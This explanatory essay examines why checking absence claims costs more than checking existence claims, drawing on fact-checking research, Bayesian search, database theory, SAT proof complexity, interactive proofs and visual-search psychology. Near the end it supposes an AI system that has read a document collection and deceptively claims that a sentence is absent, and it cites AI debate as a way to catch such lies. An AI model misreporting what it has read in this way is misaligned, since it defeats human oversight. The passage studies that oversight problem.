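# Why checking a claim of existence is cheaper than checking a claim of absence

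## Existence, absence and what each takes to check

An existence claim is a claim that a stated place or collection holds at least one thing of a stated kind, and an absence claim is a claim that it holds none. One example can prove existence, but no single example can prove absence, so absence usually takes more work to check. The difference matters to biologists who have to declare an island free of an invasive snake, editors who suspect that a contributor made up a quotation, and people who oversee AI systems that have read far more than any person could.

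Suppose someone claims that a particular sentence appears in a collection of 10,000 documents. Exactly one document contains it, and the claimant gives that document's number. The checker can then confirm the claim by opening just that document and finding the sentence. A single item that proves an existence claim once someone has checked it is called a witness.

Now suppose the claimant doesn't say which document contains the sentence. The checker has to read the documents one by one, in random order, and can stop on finding the sentence. The matching document is equally likely to be at any position from 1 to 10,000, so the checker reads an average of 10,001/2, or about 5,000, documents. If no document contains the sentence, the checker has to read all 10,000 to rule it out.

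When the checker must search either way, ruling the sentence out takes about twice as much work as finding it. When a true claim comes with the document number, ruling the sentence out takes 10,000 times as much work as confirming it. The second ratio is so much larger because the document number spares the checker a search that the claimant, or somebody before the claimant, has already done.

The ratio of 2 also assumes that only one document contains the sentence. If k documents contain it, a reader finds the first after about 10,001/(k + 1) readings. With nine matches, that is about 1,000 readings, and the ratio rises to 10. Both ratios count documents read, which may not be proportional to the time real checkers spend, and both assume the reader never overlooks the sentence.

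### True and false, existence and absence

Whether a claim asserts existence or absence is separate from whether it is true or false, so saying that truths take less work to check than falsehoods confuses the two distinctions. Write S for the collection and K(x) for "document x contains the sentence". The existence claim is then ∃x ∈ S: K(x), and the absence claim is ∀x ∈ S: ¬K(x). Each is the negation of the other, so exactly one of them is true, and a checker may be given either one.

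| Claim | What the collection holds | Is there a short proof of the right verdict? | Documents to read |
|---|---|---|---|
| True existence claim | One match | Yes: the matching document proves the claim | 1 |
| False existence claim | No match | Not in general, unless a contrary fact excludes the claim | 10,000 |
| True absence claim | No match | Not in general, unless some rule or complete index covers the whole collection | 10,000 |
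| False absence claim | One match | Yes: the matching document refutes the claim | 1 |

The work needed to check a claim depends on whether the collection contains the item, rather than on whether the claim asserts existence or absence. Finding the item once is enough to confirm a true existence claim or refute a false absence claim. If the item isn't there, refuting the existence claim takes the same full search as confirming the absence claim. *Missing Counter-Evidence Renders NLP Fact-Checking Unrealistic for Misinformation* (Glockner, Hou and Gurevych, 2022) gives the real example of a claim that Ron DeSantis, the governor of Florida, "was never asked about coronavirus". The transcript of one interview in which somebody asked him about it is enough to refute the claim.

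Grammar is a poor guide to whether a claim is about existence or absence. "This program is correct" sounds positive, but it claims that the program has no bugs. "This proof is wrong" sounds negative, but it claims that a bad step exists, so finding one would establish it.

A short proof may also exist without anybody having it. If one document does contain the sentence and nobody knows which, the checker is back to 5,000 readings on average. (Complexity theory treats the length of the shortest proof and the work of finding it as separate quantities, and has exact results about the length.)

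### When a contrary fact settles the matter

Some false existence claims are quick to refute. Suppose someone claims to have found evidence that a company was founded in 1850, but the company register gives 1920. A company has only one founding date, so this single lookup refutes the claim, and the checker does not have to search every archive that might hold a trace of an 1850 founding.

This inference requires that the recorded date be right and that the attribute take only one value. *Completeness, Recall, and Negation in Open-World Knowledge Bases* (Razniewski, Arnaout and colleagues, 2023) sets out the second condition for large databases of facts such as Wikidata. A person has only one birthplace, so if the database correctly lists Warsaw as Marie Curie's, every other city is ruled out. But a person can have several citizenships, so an entry for Poland doesn't rule out Russia or France,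 and Curie held all three.

Fabricated content is a source, quotation, event or finding that somebody made up and presented as real. Often no published fact contradicts it, because nobody publishes a notice that a conversation did not take place. Glockner and colleagues' main example is the claim that half a million sharks could die to make the COVID-19 vaccine. If the claim had been true, reporters would probably have covered it. Because it was false, nobody had written that vaccine production would spare the sharks until fact-checkers did.

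Glockner and colleagues studied how professional fact-checkers refute claims, using 100 that PolitiFact and Snopes had rated false or mostly false. They set aside 25 that involved doctored images, scam pages and similar material, and sorted the other 75 by the main way the fact-checkers had refuted them. The fact-checkers refuted only 20 by citing a contrary fact that made the claim impossible. For 49, they found the source the claim was based on and showed that it did not support the claim (35 cases) or was not credible, such as a satirical article (14). For 5, they reported that no trusted evidence supported the claim, and for 1 they relied on experts' statements.

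A fact-checker can avoid the search by tracing the claim to its source, which means checking one place instead of every place where support might lie. In the shark case, the claim came from the false premise that the vaccines contained squalene, an oil harvested from sharks. If the source gives no support, the fact-checker has shown that the claim is unsupported, but not that it is false. Whether that is enough depends on who has the burden of proof.

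The sample is small and sorting the claims took judgement, though two of the researchers agreed on 9 of 10 claims in a pilot. The sample also covers only claims that fact-checkers had chosen to check, many of which distorted something real instead of inventing it, so the share of 20 in 75 should not be applied to fabricated citations or invented quotations. But for those too, the wording of a claim does not reveal how a checker will be able to refute it. A claim about illiteracy among Moroccan women looked like one that official statistics could settle, but no comparable statistics existed, and the fact-checkers instead traced it to a decade-old funding document.

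Fabrications are easier to expose when they include details. If a made-up article is cited with a journal, volume and page number, a checker only has to open the journal at that page and see that something else is printed there. To expose a made-up remark from "somewhere in his letters", the checker has to read all the letters.

### Popper's asymmetry and its limits

Karl Popper's work on how scientists test theories contains a stricter version of this asymmetry. Popper (1959), in *Selections from The Logic of Scientific Discovery*, held that a theory that passes its tests has only temporary support, since a later test may always overthrow it. A universal statement such as "all swans are white" is an absence claim, because it means that there are no swans of any other colour. One black swan would refute it, but no number of white swans can prove it. A single unicorn would verify the existential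 statement "unicorns exist", but, in the example from the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, failing to see a unicorn in one place does not show that there are none elsewhere.

Popper was concerned with what anyone can prove at all, and his statements have no limits in space or time. Nobody can search the whole universe, past and future, so nobody can prove an unrestricted claim of absence. But a person can prove that something is absent from the 10,000 documents by reading them all. A ratio between the work of checking absence and the work of checking existence therefore makes sense for the collection, but not for the swans.

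Even a claim of existence, though easier to check, can be disputed when it counts against a theory. Popper insisted that "no conclusive disproof of a theory can ever be produced", because a defender can always reply that the results are unreliable, or that the conflict with the theory is only apparent and will disappear with better understanding. Defenders of Newton's mechanics used both replies against Einstein. Similarly, someone who holds that all swans are white could say that a black swan might have been dyed. Popper's remedy was a rule that scientists should not shield any statement from refutation, but they have to choose to adopt that rule and can break it.

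For the document collection, the single check takes little work only if everyone agrees on what would pass it. A document offered as evidence supports the claim only as well as it has been checked, and the checker may have to decide whether a paraphrase counts as the sentence, or whether somebody slipped the document into the collection last week.

### What a failed search is worth

Most searches don't cover everything, and most searchers miss things, so finding nothing usually doesn't prove absence. It does make absence more likely, and probability theory can be used to calculate by how much.

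Let p be the prior, the chance that the item exists before anyone looks. Let d be the detection probability, the chance that the search finds the item, given that the item is there. Three things can happen. The item is there and the search finds it, with probability pd. The item is there and the search misses it, with probability p(1 − d). Or there is no item, with probability 1 − p. A failed search eliminates only the first possibility, and what remains adds up to 1 − pd. So the chance that the item exists after all is

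p(1 − d) / (1 − pd).

With p = 0.5 and d = 0.9 this comes to 0.05/0.55, or about 9%. In whole numbers: of 1,000 such claims, 500 are true, and the search confirms 450 of them. It comes back empty on the other 50 and on the 500 false ones, so 50 of its 550 failures are misses. (The formula assumes that the search never raises a false alarm.)

In the running example, a perfect reader who gets through 9,000 of the 10,000 documents in random order has a 90% chance of finding the sentence if it is there (d = 0.9). If the reader starts from even odds and doesn't find the sentence, the chance that it is there falls to 33% after 5,000 documents and 9% after 9,000. A hasty reader who goes through all 10,000 but would overlook the sentence one time in ten also has d = 0.9, so finding nothing leaves the same 9% chance.

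Stephens (2011), in *A Bayesian Approach to Absent Evidence Reasoning*, found using probability theory that absence of evidence is evidence of absence under mild conditions. Someone must have looked, must not have been certain beforehand, and must have been more likely to find the evidence if the thing existed than if it did not. The formula likewise gives a result smaller than p whenever d is above zero and p is strictly between 0 and 1. The finding contradicts the common saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence, which Donald Rumsfeld used as US Secretary of Defense about the weapons that inspectors had failed to find in Iraq.

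Finding no bear tracks around a cabin is evidence that no bear has visited, unless someone staying there covers up bear tracks. If nobody looked, d is zero and the probability that a bear visited stays the same. Similarly, a company that never tested a drug for a side effect has not gained even slight evidence that the drug lacks it.

The saying is still useful mainly as a warning that evidence of absence can be very weak. Someone who has read 100 of the 10,000 documents and found nothing has d = 0.01, so a prior of 50% falls only to 49.7%. Researchers ignore this warning when they treat a statistically non-significant result as proof of no effect. In *Saying 'no' with confidence*, Halsey (2025) reminds biologists that an ordinary p-value can be evidence against the hypothesis of no effect but never for it. He recommends other tools, including equivalence tests, which check whether the data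 exclude any effect large enough to matter.

One objection comes from geology, where the rocks that would show plate tectonics in the deep past may have eroded away. Brewer, in *When Should Absence of Evidence Be Evidence of Absence?*, argues that geologists are right to treat the missing rocks as evidence of absence even when they had little hope of finding any, because doing so gives them a framework for testing related hypotheses, such as whether those rocks would have survived. This seems right as advice on what to study next, but treating the missing rocks as evidence does not make the absence more probable than the formula allows. Testing whether the rocks would have survived is a way of finding d.

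Repeating a search raises d, often slowly. *Using areas of known occupancy to identify sources of variation*, a study of raptor surveys, estimated the chance of seeing a white-headed vulture at 0.207 per visit to a territory where the birds breed. One sighting shows that the birds are present. The study estimated that observers need 13 visits without a sighting to be 95% confident that they are absent, and 21 to be 99% confident.

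Those percentages are values of d, but the chance that the birds are gone also depends on the prior. After 13 empty visits, an observer who began at even odds should still give the vultures about a 5% chance of being there, and one who began 90% sure they were there should give them a 31% chance. *Invasive species eradication* makes the same point about deciding that a pest has gone for good: the sensitivity of the search does not by itself measure success, and managers also need a prior probability of absence.

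The search for Air France Flight 447 shows how a wrong value of d can mislead searchers. The aircraft disappeared over the Atlantic on 1 June 2009 with 228 people aboard. Two ships listened for the acoustic beacons on its flight recorders for 31 days and heard nothing. *Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447* (Stone, Keller and colleagues, 2014) describes how analysts later estimated d for that search. They gave the sensors a 0.9 chance of detecting a working beacon within 1,730 metres, and each beacon a 0.8 chance of having survived the crash. With two beacons, d was 0.92 if each survived or failed independently and 0.72 if they survived or failed together. The analysts thought the second case more likely and gave it three quarters of the weight, which made d 0.77. Wherever a ship had passed close enough, they multiplied the probability of a wreck by 0.23, then rescaled the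 probabilities across the map.

The wreck lay in the area that the ships had covered. When investigators connected a recovered beacon to a fully charged battery, it gave no signal, so the true d had probably been close to zero. The analysis could still recover because nobody had set d to 1. With d = 1, the formula gives exactly zero, and no later evidence can raise that result. The analysts doubted the beacons and drew up a second map that assumed both had failed. The wreck was in a high-probability part of that map, and searchers found it in April 2011 after one week. A published comment, *Discussion of "Search for the Wreckage of Air France Flight AF 447"* (2014), observes that planners would not have found it if they had assumed the area was empty because it had been searched. Stone and colleagues concluded that they should have estimated the wreck's position and the failure of the beacons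 together, since the silence was evidence about both.

### Scope, coverage and two ways to read a record

The scope of a claim is the full set of places it is about, and coverage is the share of that scope that a search or record has included. Someone who has read 9,000 of the 10,000 documents has 90% coverage. Detection probability can be low even when coverage is high. The ships off Brazil had covered the right stretch of sea with almost no chance of detecting anything in it. A reader with 90% coverage may also have a d well below 0.9 if the unread tenth is in the locked cabinet where such a sentence would most likely be.

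A claim of absence can hardly be checked unless its scope is definite. Razniewski and colleagues give the example of Albert Einstein, who played the violin. Checking that he had no other hobbies would take a complete list of them, and no such list exists until someone decides whether going for a walk or eating chocolate counts. When the scope is definite, coverage is a fraction. In their worked example, Marie Curie received 37 awards, so a database that lists 2 of them covers about 5%.

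*On Closed World Data Bases* (Reiter, 1977) named the two possible policies for what a checker should conclude when a record has no entry. Under the closed-world assumption, whatever the record does not contain or imply is false. If an airline's database has no entry for Air Canada flight 103 connecting Vancouver with Toulouse, the checker concludes that the flight does not make that connection. Under the open-world assumption, a missing entry means only that the answer is unknown.

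Reiter's small example has four teachers, three students and a table with four entries showing who teaches whom. Asked which teachers do not teach student B, a closed-world reader names the two who have no entry for B. An open-world reader cannot name anyone, because the table might be missing an entry. To give the same answer, the open-world reader would need the negative facts written down too, and there are eight of those and only four positive ones. In a large database the negative facts far outnumber the positive ones, so hardly anyone records them.

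Under the closed reading, checking absence takes one lookup, just as checking existence does, and if there is no entry, the answer is "no". This works only if the record has no gaps, a premise Reiter states plainly. That premise is reasonable for an airline's record of its own flights but absurd for a list of everything a politician has ever said. The open reading is safe, but a reader who applies it strictly to a record of only positive facts can never answer "no". Razniewski and colleagues find both extremes unsatisfactory and describe mixed policies that treat some parts of a record as closed and leave the rest open. In the example of the 1920 founding date, the reader treated one field of the register as closed without assuming anything about the others.

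Some authors now include scope and coverage in their claims of absence. A medical review, *Glycyrrhizic Acid Class Compounds in Immune Checkpoint Inhibitor Therapy*, distinguishes "not identified by our search" from "not reported in an identified study". A reader can verify the second kind of claim by opening the study in question. The review also dates the statements that rest on its search. A single paper from before 24 September 2026 that reports one of the supposedly missing measurements would refute the statement about that measurement.

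## How long a proof of absence must be

Nobody can rule the sentence out without reading all 10,000 documents. Query complexity, the branch of computer science that studies how much of an input someone has to read to be certain of the answer, explains why. We can represent each document by a bit that is 1 if the document contains the sentence and 0 if it doesn't. Checking whether any document contains the sentence then means computing the OR of n bits (here n is 10,000), which is 1 if at least one bit is 1 and 0 otherwise.

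Here a certificate is a set of positions whose contents determine the OR of the input. To prove that the input contains a 1, the certificate needs only one position that holds a 1, whatever the other positions hold. To prove that the input contains no 1s, it must include all n positions. If it left out position 17, for example, it would also match an input with a 1 in position 17 and 0s everywhere else, whose OR is 1.

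Accepting a small risk of error doesn't help much. Suppose exactly one bit is 1, and the reader opens m positions at random. There are C(n, m) ways to choose m positions out of n, and C(n − 1, m) of them avoid the 1. The chance of missing it is therefore

C(n − 1, m) / C(n, m) = (n − m)/n = 1 − m/n.

This is why the reader who opened 9,000 of the 10,000 documents still had a 10% chance of missing the sentence.

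Sampling works far better when there are many matches to find. If 100 of the 10,000 documents contain the sentence, a random sample of 300 has just under a 5% chance of missing all of them. Finding no matches in such a sample is therefore decent evidence that fewer than 1% of the documents contain the sentence, but hardly any evidence that none do.

OR is an extreme case because one wrong bit can overturn a 0. For other ways of combining evidence, Li, Xun and colleagues (2026), in *How to Have a Sensitive Debate*, use fractional block sensitivity to work out how many sub-claims a checker must examine. Fractional block sensitivity measures how easily a few wrong sub-claims can overturn a conclusion.

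### Short witnesses and missing refutations

The count of n applies when the checker can learn what a document contains only by opening it. But a checker can read all of a logical formula and may be able to reason about its solutions without trying them one by one.

The formula (x ∨ y) ∧ (¬x ∨ z) means "x or y is true, and x is false or z is true". Each bracket is a clause. An assignment makes every variable either true or false, and it satisfies the formula if it makes every clause true. Setting x and z to true satisfies this formula, whatever y is. 3-SAT is the problem of deciding whether a formula with at most three variables per clause has a satisfying assignment.

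The statement that a formula has a satisfying assignment is an existence claim, and the assignment is its witness. If the formula has n variables, the witness is n bits long, and the checker only has to confirm that it satisfies each clause. The absence claim, that the formula has no satisfying assignment, covers all 2^n assignments, or about 10^30 for 100 variables.

In complexity theory, a yes-or-no question belongs to the class NP if every "yes" has a certificate that is short and quick to check, and to coNP if every "no" has one. Both the certificate's length and the checking time must be polynomial, meaning that they grow no faster than some fixed power of the input's length, such as its square or cube. Satisfiability is in NP, but nobody knows whether it is in coNP. A list of all 2^n failed assignments would prove that a formula has no solution, but it would be exponentially long, and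 nobody has found a kind of certificate that is short for every unsatisfiable formula.

Short certificates for all unsatisfiable formulas would provide short certificates of absence for every NP question, because any NP question can be translated quickly into one about satisfiability. Goenka and Jhanwar (2026) point out in *Subexponential-Time Provers for Sparse #3SAT* that short certificates for all claims that a formula has exactly K solutions would imply NP = coNP. Unsatisfiability is the case K = 0. Most complexity theorists expect NP and coNP to differ. If they do, then P ≠ NP as well, where P is the class of questions that a computer can answer in polynomial time without a certificate. But P and NP could differ even if every absence claim of this kind had a short proof.

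All this is about the hardest formulas, but many unsatisfiable formulas have short refutations. For example, in (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y, the last two clauses make x and y false, which contradicts the first clause.

### A proof of 200 terabytes

A Pythagorean triple is a set of three positive whole numbers with a² + b² = c², such as 3, 4 and 5. The mathematician Ronald Graham offered a prize for determining whether the positive whole numbers can be split into two sets so that neither contains a complete triple. *Solving and Verifying the Boolean Pythagorean Triples Problem via Cube-and-Conquer*, a 2016 paper by Marijn Heule, Oliver Kullmann and Victor Marek, showed that they cannot. Such a split exists for the numbers from 1 to 7,824, but not for the numbers from 1 to 7,825, and therefore not for all the positive whole numbers.

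The question is a 3-SAT problem. Each number has a variable that is true if the number is in set A and false if it is in set B. Each triple has two clauses, one requiring at least one of its three numbers to be in A and the other requiring at least one to be in B. There are about 9,500 triples up to 7,825, so the formula has about 19,000 clauses.

Storing the split of the numbers up to 7,824 takes one bit per number, or less than a kilobyte in total. A computer can check the split in a fraction of a second by going through the triples and confirming that none lies wholly in one set.

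Proving that no split exists for 7,825 means ruling out 2^7,825 possibilities, a number with more than 2,300 digits. Heule, Kullmann and Marek divided the problem into about a million cases by fixing where certain numbers go. A SAT solver, a program that looks for satisfying assignments, then showed that each case leads to a contradiction. The work took about two days on 800 processor cores, and the proof was almost 200 terabytes long. That is about 1.6 × 10^15 bits, or 200 billion times the length of the split.

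Such a proof is a long list of clauses. A separate program starts from the original formula and adds the clauses one at a time, testing each one first. In the basic test, the program assumes that the new clause is false and follows the consequences. If a clause now has only one variable left that could make it true, that variable's value is forced, which may force others. If this leads to a contradiction, the new clause must follow from the clauses already there. The format also allows certain clauses that don't follow, as long as adding them cannot turn a satisfiable formula into an unsatisfiable one. The list ends with an empty clause, which no assignment can satisfy. It also records which clauses the program can delete along the way to save memory. Nobody has to trust the solver, because an error in its reasoning would produce a clause that fails the test.

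Heule, Kullmann and Marek also published a compressed certificate of 68 gigabytes. Anyone can rebuild the full proof from it by running the solver on the cases again. The compressed file is still about 70 million times as long as the split. It saves storage, but rebuilding and checking the proof still takes tens of thousands of hours of processor time.

None of these sizes is a lower bound on proof length. One method produced a proof of two hundred terabytes, but nobody has shown that a one-page proof doesn't exist. The 200-terabyte proof is itself tiny compared with a list of all 2^7,825 splits, because a contradiction among a few numbers eliminates every split that places those numbers in the same way.

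The length of a refutation also depends on the rules of reasoning that the checker accepts. Counting refutes in one line the claim that 101 pigeons can occupy 100 holes with no two sharing. But Armin Haken proved in 1985 that in resolution, a system whose only rule combines two clauses into a new one, the number of steps needed grows exponentially with the number of pigeons. Resolution cannot count, so its proofs must work through a huge number of arrangements.

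### When absence has a short certificate

For some kinds of absence claim, mathematicians have found a rule of reasoning that always gives a short refutation. Take three conditions on two numbers x and y:

- x + y ≤ 10
- x − y ≥ 4
- y ≥ 4

Three multipliers are enough to prove that none of the infinitely many pairs works. When every condition is written with "≤", the second becomes −x + y ≤ −4 and the third becomes −y ≤ −4. The next step is to multiply the three conditions by 1, 1 and 2 and add them up. On the left, x and y cancel and leave 0. On the right, 10 − 4 − 8 leaves −2. A pair that met all three conditions would therefore make 0 ≤ −2 true. The three multipliers are the certificate, and checking it takes a few additions.

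Farkas's lemma guarantees that every system of linear inequalities with no real solution has multipliers like these. It doesn't cover systems that have real solutions but no whole-number ones. For example, the inequalities 0.2 ≤ x and x ≤ 0.8 have no whole-number solution, but no multipliers can show this, because x = 0.5 satisfies both. For systems that require whole numbers, no known kind of certificate of unsolvability is always short.

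Hall's theorem also gives short proofs that a matching doesn't exist. Suppose an employer wants to give each of 50 applicants a different job that the applicant is qualified for. If this is impossible, Hall's theorem guarantees that some group of applicants is qualified for fewer jobs, in total, than it has members. Naming five applicants who together qualify for only four jobs proves that no assignment works, without checking the possible assignments. The pigeonhole example is a simple case, with 101 pigeons as the applicants and 100 holes as the jobs.

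Calling a number prime is also a claim of absence, since it means that no whole number between 1 and the number itself divides it. In 1975 Vaughan Pratt showed that every prime has a short proof of primality, called a certificate. For 23, the certificate starts with 5. Dividing 5^22 by 23 leaves a remainder of 1, while 5^11 leaves 22 and 5^2 leaves 2. Since 2 and 11 are the only primes that divide 22, these remainders imply that the powers of 5 go through 22 different remainders before they repeat, which must be all the numbers from 1 to 22. A number that shares a factor with 23 cannot be among them, so 23 is prime. The checker also needs to know that 11 is prime, so the certificate includes the same kind of evidence for 11, and so on down to 2. The certificate's total length grows only about as fast as the square of the number of digits in the prime.

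Each of these theorems turns a claim that one thing is absent into a claim that another exists. The checker can then verify a witness, which is a list of multipliers, an overcrowded group, or a number with the right powers. For satisfiability in general, nobody has found a theorem that does this with a witness of polynomial length.

### Questioning a prover instead of reading a proof

A checker who can ask questions may need to read far less than one who can only read a written proof. In the sum-check protocol, which Carsten Lund, Lance Fortnow, Howard Karloff and Noam Nisan devised around 1990, a fast checker questions a prover that may have enormous computing power and may be lying. The checker can become almost certain that a formula has no solutions without reading a refutation.

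The checker first turns the formula into a polynomial, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The clause x ∨ y becomes 1 − (1 − x)(1 − y), which equals 1 if the clause is true and 0 if it is false. The product of all the clause polynomials is a polynomial g that is 1 at every satisfying assignment and 0 at every other. The sum of g over all 2^n assignments is therefore the number of solutions, and the claim that there are no solutions becomes the claim that this sum is 0.

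Unlike the formula, the polynomial also has a value when x is 5 or 1,000, which corresponds to no assignment at all. The checker uses these extra points to test the prover, in a series of rounds:

1. The prover leaves the first variable open, calls it T, and adds up g over all the 0/1 values of the other variables. The result is a polynomial g₁(T) in one variable, which the prover sends.
2. The checker confirms that g₁(0) + g₁(1) equals the claimed sum.
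3. The checker picks a random number r₁, and the prover now has to justify the value g₁(r₁). This is the same kind of claim with one variable fewer.
4. After n rounds every variable has a random value. The checker computes g at that single point from the formula and compares it with what the prover's last message implies.

For (x ∨ y) ∧ ¬x ∧ ¬y, the polynomial is g(x, y) = (x + y − xy)(1 − x)(1 − y). An honest prover sends g₁(T) = T − T², and the checker finds 0 + 0 = 0, as claimed. Suppose the checker picks 5. The prover must now justify g₁(5) = −20, and sends g₂(T) = −20 + 36T − 16T². The checker adds g₂(0) = −20 and g₂(1) = 0, which gives −20 as it should, and picks 3. Here g₂(3) is −56. Working directly from the formula, the checker gets g(5, 3) = (−7)(−4)(−2) = −56, and accepts. (In the real protocol, both sides keep only the remainders after dividing by a large prime p, and the checker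 picks its random numbers from 0 to p − 1.)

Suppose that the formula does have a solution and the prover claims that it has none. The true g₁ would fail the check in step 2, so the prover has to send a different polynomial. Two different polynomials of degree d can agree at no more than d points. Unless the checker happens to pick one of those points, the prover must defend a false value in the next round, and the same is true in every later round. In the last step, the checker computes the value itself and so detects a false one. Goenka and Jhanwar give the standard bound that, for a 3-SAT formula with m clauses, the checker accepts a false claim with a probability of at most 3m/p, however powerful the prover is.

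The checker's work grows only in proportion to n + m. For the Pythagorean formula, the checker would do tens of thousands of arithmetic operations instead of checking a 200-terabyte proof. The numbers are long because p must be larger than 2^n, but a laptop could handle them, and the chance of error would be too small to matter.

But the prover has to do far more work, because the standard method computes the messages by adding up g over all remaining assignments, which takes about 2^n steps. Nobody could do that for the Pythagorean formula. The SAT solver succeeded because it could discard huge blocks of splits after one contradiction, but its refutation does not supply the sums that a sum-check prover needs. So the protocol saves the checker's time only if somebody else can do the prover's computation.

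The checker's random numbers turn the prover's messages into weighted sums instead of counts, so a faster way to count solutions does not automatically make the prover faster. Goenka and Jhanwar showed that the prover can still use counting algorithms from October 2026, with no change for the checker. For formulas in which the number of clauses grows in proportion to the number of variables, their prover needs about 2^(n/√log n) steps, up to a constant factor in the exponent.

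Anyone with enough time can check the 200-terabyte proof, but the conversation convinces only the checker who takes part in it. Someone who reads the transcript later can't tell whether the checker picked its numbers at random after seeing each message or agreed on them with the other side in advance.

### After the Exponential Time Hypothesis

The algorithms behind that faster prover also overturned a common assumption about how hard it is to prove absence. In 1999, Russell Impagliazzo and Mohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which holds that for some constant c above 0, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps on the hardest formulas with n variables. Researchers had long had algorithms faster than trying all 2^n assignments, taking about 1.31^n steps, but under ETH they could lower that base only so far. The strong version (SETH) holds that as the permitted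 clause length grows, no algorithm can do much better than trying every assignment.

Both hypotheses are false. OpenAI announced a refutation on 26 October 2026, and Anthropic followed with its own. According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal Claude model found the core of the algorithm on 16 October with no human input, and the proof is also written in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Lance Fortnow, one of the inventors of the sum-check protocol, explains the result in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). For any fixed clause length, OpenAI's algorithm takes about 2^(n·log log n/√log n) steps, again up to a constant factor in the exponent. This exponent grows more slowly than any fixed fraction of n, so exhaustive search is far from optimal for large enough formulas.

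The algorithms count solutions, so they can establish absence as well as existence. If a formula has no solutions, the count is zero, and a record of the computation is a refutation that anyone can check. So for any c above 0, every unsatisfiable 3-SAT formula has a refutation shorter than 2^(cn) once n is large enough.

The new algorithm also disproves a nondeterministic version of SETH that Marco Carmosino and colleagues proposed in 2016. Under that hypothesis, a checker needs almost 2^n steps to confirm that the hardest formulas with long enough clauses are unsatisfiable, even with the best possible certificate. But a checker can ignore the certificate and run the algorithm, which takes far fewer steps.

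Some weaker hypotheses are still open. *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026) proposes replacing ETH with an assumption from 1990, which is equivalent to the claim that no algorithm solves 3-SAT in 2^(n^c) steps for any fixed c below 1. Many results derived from ETH also follow from this assumption, with slightly smaller exponents. The new algorithms don't contradict it or the corresponding assumption about the length of refutations. Brunner and colleagues add that a version of SETH for formulas with no limit on clause length remains open.

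The same gap explains why P versus NP and NP versus coNP are still open. For a formula with n = 2^100 variables, √log n is 10, so the faster of the new bounds reduces the exponent from n to n/10, ignoring constant factors. That is still about 10^29, whereas an algorithm that takes n³ steps would have an exponent of 300. Proving that P = NP would require an algorithm with a polynomial bound for all formulas, and proving that NP = coNP would require refutations of polynomial length. A faster algorithm can't prove that either pair of classes differs, because that requires ruling out every possible algorithm or every possible kind of certificate.

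The result also does not speed up all of NP. As Computational Complexity explains, translating problems such as the travelling salesman into 3-SAT adds so many variables that the gain disappears. In November 2026 Anthropic and OpenAI each proved VP ≠ VNP, which Aaronson (2026), in *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*, describes as an algebraic analogue of P ≠ NP and a traditional warm-up for it. VP ≠ VNP concerns how many additions and multiplications it takes to compute certain polynomials, and proving it does not settle whether P ≠ NP.

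The new algorithms change nothing for formulas that anyone will ever write down. Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm is still an exhaustive search on every input with fewer than 2^131,071 variables and clauses, far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. Anthropic's algorithm starts to outperform earlier methods at smaller sizes, but these are still far out of reach. In *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, Majdoddin (2026) improved it and estimated that it would overtake the best earlier methods at about 2^420 clauses when counting solutions to formulas with as many clauses as variables. He also proved that, for 3-SAT in general, no algorithm in a class that includes this one can gain below about 2^6,000 variables, however its constants are tuned. In Computational Complexity's *Another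 Step Towards Optiland* (2026), Fortnow predicts that no version will ever beat the method that practical SAT solvers use. Someone refuting the 7,825-variable Pythagorean formula today would still use a SAT solver.

### From formulas to factual claims

Worst-case theory describes how the work grows on the hardest inputs of each size, so it does not predict how hard a particular claim will be to check. Even if NP ≠ coNP, most of the absence claims that a fact-checker meets could have short proofs, as the false founding date does when the company register is right. If NP = coNP, every true absence claim in a coNP problem would have a certificate of polynomial length, but the certificates might still be too long to use in practice.

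A search through documents is also more like the OR of n bits than like a formula. A formula is a short description of all 2^n of its assignments, so the checker can read it in full and then reason about them, but a pile of unread documents has no such description. The result that absence takes n readings does not depend on any unproved hypothesis, so nothing that happened in October 2026 affects it. It does depend on the assumption that any document might contain the sentence, whatever the others contain. That assumption fails in a collection with a sorted index, for example, where a few lookups may be enough.

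Interaction with a single prover doesn't remove the need for n readings either. At the end of the sum-check protocol, the checker has to compute one value of the polynomial without help. It can compute this value from the clauses of a formula, but for unread documents the value would depend on what every one of them contains.

No other way of questioning the prover would do better. Suppose an AI system has read all 10,000 documents, knows that only document 6,212 contains the sentence, and claims that none does. It can answer every question as an honest system would if the sentence were absent. The checker can catch the lie only by opening document 6,212. After the checker reads m of the n documents at random, the chance of having missed it is 1 − m/n, the same as if the checker had asked no questions.

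A second system that has also read the documents, and that gains by exposing the lie, can name document 6,212. *Debate is efficient with your time* (Brown-Cohen, Irving and colleagues, 2026) shows that, in principle, a judge with two such opponents can decide any question in PSPACE (the questions a computer can answer with a polynomial amount of memory) by reading a number of bits proportional to log n.

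## How people decide that something is not there

A person who searches alone has no opponent to point out what they missed, so they must decide when to stop looking and answer "it isn't there". Psychologists study this decision with a task called visual search. Participants look for a target, such as a T among Ls, in a set of items scattered over a screen. They press one key if the target is there and another if it isn't. The target usually appears on half of the trials. Experimenters vary the number of items and record errors and response times.

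### How much longer absence takes

In *Visual Search*, Wolfe (2020) gives the example of people looking for a patch of plastic among patches of stone. Each extra patch added about 35 milliseconds to their response time when the plastic was there and 81 milliseconds when it wasn't.

The simplest explanation is that people check the items one at a time in random order, like the reader of the 10,000 documents. If each check takes c milliseconds, an extra item adds c/2 on average when the target is present and c when it is absent. If c/2 is the 35 milliseconds, then c is 70, and an extra patch of stone should add 70 milliseconds to an "absent" answer, but the real figure was somewhat higher.

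The predicted ratio of 2 applies to the time per added item, not to the total response time, which also includes seeing the display and pressing a key. If those together take 500 milliseconds and each check takes 70, a search of four patches averages 675 milliseconds when the target is present (2.5 checks) and 780 when it is absent (4 checks), a difference of only 16%.

The ratio became well known through experiments that Anne Treisman and Garry Gelade published in 1980, which used displays of 1 to 30 or more items. Pashler (1987) notes that when Treisman and Gelade made the colours and shapes harder to tell apart, the time per item changed substantially but the ratio stayed at about 2.

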